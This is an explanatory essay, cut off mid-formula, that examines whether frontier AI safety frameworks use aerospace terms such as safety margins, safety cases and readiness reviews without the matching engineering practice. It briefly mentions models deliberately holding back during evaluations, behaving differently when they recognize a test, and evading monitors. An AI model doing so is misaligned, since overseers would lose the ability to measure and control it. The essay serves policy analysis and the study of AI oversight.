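# The charge that frontier AI safety frameworks borrow aerospace terms without aerospace practice

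## What are AI safety frameworks accused of borrowing?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models of the day, which the industry calls frontier models, sets out how it will assess and limit the severe risks they pose. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, wrote its framework around events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Companies draft these documents themselves. Much of the vocabulary, including "safety margins", "readiness", "defense in depth" and "safety cases", comes from older industries in which a failure can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. Critics, several of them safety engineers, object that the companies use these terms without adopting the practice that gave them their authority.

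### How a framework works

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, was the first frontier AI safety framework. It followed an idea put forward that year by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories that had not.

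The documents change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own policy in August 2026; most of the existing text dated from December 2023.

The frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for these rules and for New York's RAISE Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices align with the new legal requirements.

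In a typical framework, the company picks a way in which a model could contribute to disaster, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. The company compares models to this threshold by running evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. If the results come close to the threshold, the company tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and adds protections against misuse. If it cannot do that in time, it holds the model back or stops developing it. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in only eight.

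Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model would need level 3 safeguards if, for example, it completed half of a fixed list of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Level 3 required enough security that criminals, though not necessarily states, would be unlikely to steal the weights, and intensive probing by experts before release. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical models during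 development as well as at release.

Safety engineering aims to keep systems such as aircraft and reactors from harming people, property or the environment. Its basic unit is the hazard, a state of a system that can lead to harm in a given environment. Having nearly empty fuel tanks is a hazard for an airliner over the Atlantic, but not for one parked at the gate. Risk tolerance is a separate concept, the amount of risk a society or an organization is willing to bear. A risk threshold, derived from that tolerance, is the level above which someone must act. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives an example from nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr recommended an upper limit of about $10^{-4}$ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million.

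A capability threshold differs from a risk threshold because it describes what a model can do. Two models might cross the same capability threshold but pose very different risks, because one runs on a locked-down server and anyone can download the other. Knowing that a model has crossed the threshold therefore isn't enough to estimate an expected number of deaths, and much of the dispute over frameworks is about this difference between capability and risk.

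### Where the words come from

"Aerospace" is a loose label for where these terms come from. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965. They later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Defense in depth was a military term for successive defensive lines before reactor designers used it for successive layers of protection.

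The term "red-teaming" also comes from the military, and it took on a different meaning in AI. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack on an organization to see whether the defenders notice and respond. AI red-teaming means deliberately probing a model for harmful outputs or weak safeguards, without testing an organization's defenders.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, which prescribe how laboratories must handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison fails in one respect, because the top biosafety levels cover existing pathogens while the higher AI levels cover systems that nobody has built. It said the policy would therefore involve some "building the airplane while flying it", which no aviation authority would allow.

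Elsewhere, the companies and their advisers have explicitly claimed the connection to aerospace. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that its layered defenses draw on "aerospace, nuclear power, and autonomous vehicles". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases to AI developers partly because aviation and nuclear power already use them. In October 2026, David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, urged the industry to copy the layered safeguards of aviation or nuclear power. *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Japan Today's report on his article, treats aviation and nuclear power as interchangeable. The borrowing has recently extended to institutions, with Anthropic proposing a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator of civil aircraft, as the Institute for Security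 and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

In this debate, "aerospace" usually means safety-critical industry in general. The shorthand does little harm as long as readers remember that these industries do not all work the same way. In type certification, a regulator approves an aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements before the aircraft enters service. Safety cases developed under more flexible regulation, in which the authority sets a goal and the operator argues that it has met it. A company could fall short of the standards of one tradition and still have some defense under the other.

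### The charge, taken apart

The complaint that AI companies have the words without the practice contains three claims, which need different evidence and could fail separately.

One criticism is that AI developers have no validated models (here meaning calculations or simulations, not AI systems). Aircraft engineers can predict how a wing will behave under a load because they have checked their calculations against real wings. Nobody has a comparable way to predict what a large AI system will do in a situation its developers have not tried. Khlaaf and Myers West, citing the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby among others, add that no standard method exists for assessing "general" safety, because an assessor has to know what the system is for and where it will run.

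Another criticism is that the test data are inadequate. Certification tests concern a particular design and its requirements, whereas AI evaluations often consist of generic tasks. Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason to expect a good score on puzzles to carry over to a system that selects military targets.

The remaining claim is that nobody enforces the standard. An aviation authority can refuse to certify an aircraft even if the manufacturer is satisfied with the design. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. This claim was stronger in 2023 than it is now, since California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, though developers still set their own thresholds.

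The claims are separate in practice as well as on paper. Next month, a legislature could give an agency the power to refuse release, but the agency would still have no validated model on which to base its decision.

These accusations share an argument, which Feakins and colleagues set out almost as a syllogism. Advocates of AI safety cases justify them by the record of safety cases in dangerous industries. That record supports the AI version only if developers adopt the techniques behind it as well as the name. If they do not, the record is irrelevant, and they should call their documents something else. Feakins and colleagues find that AI work has so far diverged a long way from the practice it cites, but they want to improve the borrowing rather than end it. OpenAI partly concedes the point. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases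 "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing their meanings. They write about military AI, but their argument also applies to the company frameworks because, in their view, developers are offering the same kind of capability evaluation as a basis for defense use.

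The argument begins with Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors, and who helped found quantitative risk analysis. In Starr's view, technologists estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and society decides how much of it to bear. He held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with the estimate, and that letting technical experts also make the decision is a mark of autocracy.

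He insisted on this partly because people can count the same harm in different ways, and no measurement can settle which mix of them is right. On what Starr called an individual scale, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, although the number of lost days is equal. A societal scale focuses on events that kill many people at once. Starr thought that autocratic governments and military organizations relied too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies mixed the two.

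No legislature or international body has yet settled a risk tolerance for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have instead set thresholds to suit themselves, citing a race with China and "speculative" existential risks. The changed vocabulary helps the companies do this. To an engineer, safety means that a system does not harm its surroundings. In AI, the word often refers to limits on what a model can do or to alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. A system can do exactly what its designers intend and still hurt people, so aligning it does not make it safe in the engineering sense. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about how AI companies use "safety case". They conclude that the terms imply compliance with safety and defense standards that the systems do not meet, and that the officials responsible for managing risk may approve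 systems with only "a veneer of safety".

The objection drawn from Starr seems hard to answer. A company that picks its own risk threshold is deciding for people who had no say, even if it picks well. The historical contrast is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West present American safety thresholds as largely the product of broad democratic deliberation, yet the nuclear figure they quote is a recommendation by Starr, a technologist. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission safety goals they also cite date from 1983, when American utilities had been running commercial reactors for more than two decades. They acknowledge that setting such goals can take decades. So nuclear power also began operating without an agreed threshold, but from early on it had a licensing authority that could refuse permission.

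### Confidence without numbers

A second line of criticism comes from three writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI much smarter than people could destroy humanity. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The three speak for themselves, not for the whole institute.

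Collman and colleagues argue that a risk policy should require a company to estimate the total risk of its work and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefit. This means estimating how likely the company is to overlook a dangerous capability, miss it in testing, or fail to find adequate protection against it, and how much risk remains after every safeguard is in place. None of the five frameworks specifies how much residual risk the company would accept or includes a process for estimating probabilities. Collman and colleagues contrast this with NASA, which often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds that would make it halt. They also point to the oil industry, where investigators of accidents and near misses try to document risks that nobody had expected, so that each has a plan or a manager's signature attached.

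The critics' most telling evidence is a set of sentences from the frameworks to which they add, in braces, the words they think the company left out. Anthropic wrote that its level 2 standard "is appropriate for all of our current models", and the critics put "we believe" in front. Google DeepMind wrote of models that "pose risks of severe harm", and the critics add "we assess to". Each insertion marks a place where a framework presents a test result as a fact about the model. Evaluations give a lower bound on ability. If testers fail to get a model to do something dangerous, a more skillful user may still succeed, and a capable model might deliberately hold back during the test.

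Anyone can check that the numbers are missing, but it is less certain that their absence shows unreasonable confidence, since a company might omit a probability because it has none it could defend. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today", which does not suggest overconfidence. Collman and colleagues argue that good engineering practice requires a number even when it is a guess, and that leaving a risk out of a framework in effect treats it as small enough to omit. I would claim only that the frameworks are worded more confidently than their evidence supports; the people who wrote them may not have been overconfident. Some of the wording has also changed, since OpenAI has replaced the 2023 text that Collman and colleagues reviewed.

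### Critics who disagree with one another

Both groups of critics want explicit risk thresholds, hold up nuclear power as an example, and think the companies have an interest in answers that make them look good. But they disagree sharply about the size and nature of the danger. Khlaaf and Myers West put "existential" in quotation marks and regard talk of such risks as a pretext for lowering standards. Collman and colleagues think that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence at the present level of understanding, "the most likely outcome is disaster".

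The difference affects what a better framework would contain. Khlaaf and Myers West want assessors to examine a specific system in a specific use, and would leave out speculative capabilities because nobody can verify claims about them. Collman and colleagues want an estimate that includes those dangers, even ones nobody has thought of yet. A company that rewrote its policy to satisfy AI Now would probably delete much of what MIRI considers the policy's purpose.

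They also differ, less visibly, over who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Collman and colleagues ask each company to state how much residual risk it will accept from its own work. Under Starr's rule, that is the one question a technologist should not answer for everyone else. The conflict is smaller if the companies give their figures to regulators who can halt the work, an arrangement Collman and colleagues would welcome.

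Both criticisms assume that readers trust the frameworks more than they should, and Khlaaf and Myers West partly blame the borrowed words. Nobody appears to have measured that effect. Khlaaf and Myers West base their argument on what the terms mean to defense officials, and report no survey or experiment. Collman and colleagues infer the effect from the companies' prose. A test would not be difficult. Researchers could give two groups of officials the same policy, with "safety case" and "defense in depth" in one group's copy and plain descriptions of the same documents and safeguards in the other's, and ask how far they would rely on it.

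The evidence that borrowed terms mislead readers is circumstantial. Feakins and colleagues observe that the International AI Safety Report, a prominent survey of the research, takes its definition of a safety case from papers on AI and not from the engineering literature. The AI version of the term has evidently spread, but this does not show that it misled anyone. Williams and Freund offer more direct evidence. They remark that many people took Anthropic's old promise to pause as binding, although a footnote had always allowed exceptions. This is evidence that readers trusted a framework beyond what its text supported, but the promise was in ordinary English and used no engineering terms.

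## Do AI frameworks have safety margins in the engineering sense?

Of the borrowed terms, "safety margin" is the easiest to check, because aircraft engineers calculate it. They start from the greatest load they expect a structure to meet in service, which US rules call the limit load. They multiply this by a factor of safety to get the load the structure must survive. The margin is the strength left over beyond that requirement, as a fraction of it:

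$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{failure load}}{\text{factor of safety} \times \text{greatest expected load}} - 1$$

For airliners, section 25.303 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets the factor of safety at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. A wing must hold one and a half times its greatest expected load, and a neighboring section requires it to do so for at least three seconds. A margin of zero means the wing exactly meets this requirement. Such a wing is still far from breaking in service, because the margin includes only the strength beyond the factor of 1.5.

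### Two broken wings

An aircraft's wings must withstand 1.5 times limit load, the highest load expected in service. In January 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a test 777 upward until they broke at about 154% of limit load, which gives a margin of 1.54 / 1.5 − 1, or about +0.03. In February 2006, Airbus broke the wing of a test A380 at about 145%, a margin of about −0.03. The A380's wing failed the test even though it could carry about 45% more than the highest load Airbus expected. Airbus added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement, and regulators certified the aircraft that December.

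Nine percentage points separated a pass from a failure only because regulators had set the requirement before anyone tested a wing. If the rule had called for an "appropriate" margin, Airbus could have argued, with some justification, that 45% was appropriate.

The figure of 1.5 is a convention that goes back to the 1930s. Nobody derived it from a target probability of failure, so it would be unfair to demand that AI developers derive their own figure from theory. A wing's margin is informative because engineers can measure the load on the wing, find the load at which it breaks, and use a model, checked against earlier tests, to relate flight conditions to the forces inside the structure. If any of these is missing, someone can still write down a ratio and call it a margin, but it won't show how far away the danger is.

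### The O-rings

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal those joints, and NASA knew that gas had eroded some of the O-rings on earlier flights.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, described in an appendix to its report how officials had come to accept erosion of the shuttle's O-rings. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

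Feynman called this a strange use of the term and compared the O-ring to a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load without cracking, to allow for unexpectedly heavy traffic or flaws in the steel. If ordinary traffic cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers had not intended the O-rings to erode, so any erosion meant that the design had failed.

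The officials had measured the depth of erosion, and the cutting experiment gave them a failure point of sorts, but they lacked a sound model of how deep the erosion might go next time. NASA had fitted a curve to earlier results, but Feynman noted that some of the erosion in those results was twice as deep as the curve predicted. People in aerospace can therefore misuse the term too, but the field defines it precisely enough that Feynman could show the officials had misused it.

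### Anthropic's shrinking buffer

Of the AI versions of a safety margin, the "safety buffer" in Anthropic's 2023 policy is closest to the engineering one, because it had a unit and a size. The unit was effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. A new model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training compute.

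The adjustment matters because raw compute has become a poor guide to ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Much of their ability came from better algorithms.

Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and better tools. Because a model might become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous.

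Suppose a test gives warning at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger begins at 6. A model at just under 1 unit passes. Anthropic must test again by the time the model reaches 4 units, which leaves a factor of 6 / 4, or 1.5, before the danger begins. The airliner rule happens to use the same factor.

However, the buffer was not measured from a known failure point. Boeing learned the load at which the 777's wing failed by testing a wing until it broke. Anthropic could not learn how much effective compute would let a model help someone build a biological weapon without training that model, so it had to guess the amount and apply the sixfold buffer to its guess. Training the larger model would show whether the earlier tests had given enough warning, but by then Anthropic would need a new buffer for the next model.

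Effective compute was also a weak unit because it captured gains from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but did not capture later gains well. The 2023 policy partly dealt with later gains by counting a model as dangerous if it could gain the relevant ability through further techniques costing less than 1% of its total training cost. That allowance would cover cheap improvements made after a test, but not an expensive second stage of training.

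The next version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the number and required only that models fall "sufficiently far below" a capability threshold. It kept the fourfold interval but doubled the three-month one to six months. It allowed "headroom" in case a customer fine-tuned a model, or a thief stole one and improved it, in the months after testing. But Anthropic conceded in a footnote that such effects were very hard to estimate, and explained in another that it counted fine-tuning progress in months because it had no metric for it.

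For AI research, Anthropic replaced the compute buffer with a buffer made of tasks. A model would cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or dramatically speed up AI progress. To rule this out, Anthropic would test whether the model could do easier work, a wide range of software jobs that take two to eight hours. A model that could not do those jobs presumably could not do the researcher's either. This is a sensible warning sign, and outsiders can understand it more easily than a ratio of effective compute. But nobody knew how much more training it would take to get from a model that could do the software jobs to one that could do the research.

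The 2024 policy was stricter in one respect, because Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. The two 2025 revisions kept this approach. The February 2026 rewrite moved the judgment into Risk Reports, periodic assessments in which Anthropic argues how much catastrophic risk its models pose. These reports can reflect far more evidence than a ratio can. But readers can't work out from any of the later policies how much room Anthropic meant to leave, as they could from the 2023 policy.

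### A required margin of no particular size

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses the engineering term itself. Measure 4.1, which calls for the risk tiers, also requires companies that sign the code to apply a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate", and it must take three kinds of uncertainty into account:

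- The source of the risk may change, for example because a model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to draw out everything the model could do.
- The safeguards may work less well than expected, for example because users find ways around them.

The measure gives a good list of what can go wrong, and a better one than the 2023 buffer, which did not cover the failure of safeguards. But it sets no number or unit for the margin. A company that places a tier at 50% success on a set of dangerous tasks could act at 25% or at 49% and describe either as an appropriate margin.

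A single margin covering all three uncertainties would be hard to set because they have no common unit. Weak metal lowers the load at which a wing breaks, and a strong gust raises the load on it, so engineers can measure both as forces and cover them with one factor. There is no agreed way to add a possible improvement in a model's biology skills to the chance that someone evades a filter. A company could set a separate margin for each uncertainty, but Measure 4.1 does not require it.

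The measure usefully includes the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties to consider. A company could record how often its tests had underestimated earlier models, and by how much, and set its margin from that record. If past tests had missed by up to 15 percentage points, a margin of 5 would be too small. The record would give outsiders a reason to accept or reject the size of the margin, though it would not show where the danger begins.

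### A speed limit in perplexity

The most recent attempt to quantify how far AI models are from being dangerous came from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, reported how well OpenAI's models predict text and argued that developers should base shared safety standards partly on this measure.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To score a model, researchers show it text that it did not see in training and record the probability $p_i$ that it gave to each token before seeing it. They then average over all $N$ tokens:

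$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one-quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so ranking models by either gives the same order, and both terms appear in the debate.

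In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2 if the loss uses natural logarithms. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

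Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they described perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be.

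A limit placed short of danger is a kind of safety margin, so it has the same requirements as a wing's margin, including a measured quantity. Perplexity meets that requirement best because it is a definite number that researchers can compute without deciding which abilities matter. Comparing perplexity across companies is harder because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token.

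If one company splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and its model has a total loss of 900, the loss per token is 0.90. If another company splits the same passage into 1,300 tokens and its model predicts the passage exactly as well, the total is still 900, but the loss per token is 0.69. That is inside Pachocki's window, although the second model is no better than the first. Researchers can remove this distortion by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and using the same text for every model. OpenAI staff responded to the criticism by saying that this adjustment was easy, and they seem to be right.

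The failure point is less clear. "I don't know what those capabilities will be", Pachocki wrote of the abilities he expects in the window, adding that developers may not be testing for them today. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, his post also lists an "unknown floor" among the difficulties. Even a perfect model could not fully predict text, so loss cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a survey of reactions by the blogger TheZvi (2026), includes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

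### Kaplan's reply

Finally, a margin needs a model that links the measured quantity to the danger, and the evidence against perplexity is strongest on this point. It comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published his company's own loss figures on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss measures a model after pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which the model learns by trial and reward to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

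Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Faisal reported the figures below.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
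| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss differ by 22 points in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

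TheZvi noticed that OpenAI's graph puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at about the same loss, though the models are almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to train models to a lower loss than GPT-4's, the limit would have done little to stop OpenAI from building GPT-5.2.

Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A safety margin requires an upper bound. To show that a wing will hold, for example, an engineer must know that the load will not exceed some value. A high loss therefore does not show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

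Kaplan had two further objections, both about how companies would respond to a limit. One is that they could evade it with almost no downside by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss but leave the model just as capable. The other is that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against human intentions. As evidence, the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reported him as saying that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and that flawed ones appear to have contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make models more dangerous at a given loss.

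These objections also apply to Anthropic's own 2023 buffer. It measured effective compute, which has the same blind spot as loss, and relied on tests every three months and an assumption about cost to cover later training. Kaplan's figures suggest that a model could have gone far past a danger point without using up the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic would have had to rely on the three-month tests to notice.

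Perplexity can still be useful despite these problems. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to track and build limits around, and Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a limit on perplexity would be good, though worse than other ways of slowing AI development. They write that a company could game such a limit, but less easily than it could game a promise to write a viable safety case, because perplexity is at least a concrete number.

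Kaplan wants companies to track three other things alongside loss: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Altman and Brockman also want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The monitoring test looks the most like an engineering margin, because its failure point has a clear meaning. Suppose a company needs its monitors to catch 95% of harmful actions, and in tests they catch 98%. The company can report a margin of three percentage points and see if it shrinks from one model to the next. But a model might behave differently when it recognizes a test, so the 98% may not hold in use.

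### When a margin without a number helps

Everyone who tests AI models knows that the tests miss things. Supporters of the frameworks can reasonably argue that a developer who allows for this, even by an amount nobody can justify, makes a more cautious decision than one who takes the results at face value.

The logic is sound, though limited. Suppose a company strengthens its safeguards when a model's test score reaches a threshold $T$. If it instead acts at $T - m$, where $m$ is any positive allowance, it will act in every case where it would have acted before, and in some others too. This is true even if nobody knows the right value of $m$.

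In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections of level 3, although it had not established that the model needed them. Under its policy, being unable to rule out that need was a reason to apply them. This margin changed the decision even though Anthropic could not have stated it as a figure.

The defense holds only if the company fixes the threshold $T$ before it sees the results. If it can move $T$ afterward, it can raise $T by as much as the allowance lowers it and still say its policy has a margin. Whoever applies the allowance must also know whether evaluations overstate or understate ability. Evaluations give only a lower bound on ability, so acting early is the right correction.

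The size of a margin also matters, even when nobody can calculate how large it should be. In the earlier example, the threshold was 50% on a set of tasks. If the company acts at 40% and its tests understate ability by 5 points, a model whose true rate is 52% will score 47%, and the company will catch it. If the tests understate ability by 20 points, the same model will score 32%, and the company won't act. The allowance still makes the company more cautious, but it is too small to cover the second error, so calling it a "margin" could mislead readers.

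The officials who cleared the shuttle to fly calculated their "safety factor" only after they knew a seal was already failing, and used it as a reason to keep flying. An AI company would do the same if it found a worrying test result, observed that the model was still some way from causing a disaster, and called that distance its safety margin.

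## Are readiness decisions and safety cases in AI backed by evidence?

NASA held a flight readiness review, usually about two weeks before each space shuttle launch, to decide whether the shuttle could fly. Readiness in this sense is a judgment, based on evidence and stated criteria, that a system may be put into use. A safety case is the argument that should support this judgment, so a company that declares an AI model ready for release should be able to produce one.

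NASA's engineering rules state in advance what a team must show to pass the review. The team's tests and analyses must cover the hardware and software that will fly, and the team must have resolved any open problems or justified flying with them. The managers responsible for different parts of the mission then sign a certificate that records what each of them vouched for.

The procedure still leaves the decision to the person in charge. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declared the shuttle Discovery "no-go" because foam might break off its fuel tank and strike it. A foam strike had led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia three years earlier. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Both men put their objections in writing but did not fight the decision, since the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter on the International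 Space Station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. Reviewers can also be wrong, as they were when they cleared Challenger thirteen days before it broke apart.

### Who decides that an OpenAI model is ready

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs the same kind of decision. Under the second version, issued in April 2025, OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the "Critical" level could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For example, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat.

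Staff write one report on what a model can do and, if the model reaches a threshold, another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. A committee of the board can reverse that decision.

On paper, this is close to a flight readiness review, with criteria, evidence and a known person who decides, but the criterion for passing is much looser. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient. An aircraft maker's required factor of safety doesn't depend on its competitors' designs, but OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the competitor has done so, acknowledge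 the change publicly, and judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined how much the framework obliges OpenAI to do. They used a method from the study of designed objects, which sorts an object's features by how strongly they push people toward or away from an action. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving. They sorted the framework's provisions by whether the wording demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action. They also compared the risks the framework covers with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalog that MIT researchers maintain.

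An analysis of OpenAI's safety framework found that its wording asks the company to evaluate only a small minority of cataloged AI risks. The wording also encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" capability for enabling severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. The analysis concluded that the framework does not guarantee any mitigation.

This finding is about the policy's wording, and OpenAI may do much more than the text requires. Coverage is low partly because the MIT catalog includes risks such as misinformation and lost jobs, which a policy about catastrophes would naturally leave out. The chief executive's discretion is a more serious problem. Griffin had similar discretion at NASA, but Scolese and O'Connor could judge the foam against written criteria for acceptable risk. If members of OpenAI's advisory group object that the safeguards do not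 "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the chief executive can simply reply that they do.

### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot and claims that members of the public will not be able to get instructions for making a nerve agent from it. As evidence, the company reports that expert testers tried 300 times and failed every time. To get from this evidence to the claim, the company needs an argument, which must establish at least that:

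- the public will use the same chatbot, with the same filters, that the testers attacked;
- the testers were as skilled and persistent as real attackers;
- the people grading the answers would have recognized a partial success;
- attackers have no easier route, such as stealing the model's weights and removing its protections.

Each of these is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence. Safety engineers often draw the claims and evidence as a tree, with the main claim at the top and test results, inspections and calculations at the bottom.

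Writing out the argument also shows how much the 300 failures prove. If each attempt had a probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance that all 300 would fail is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

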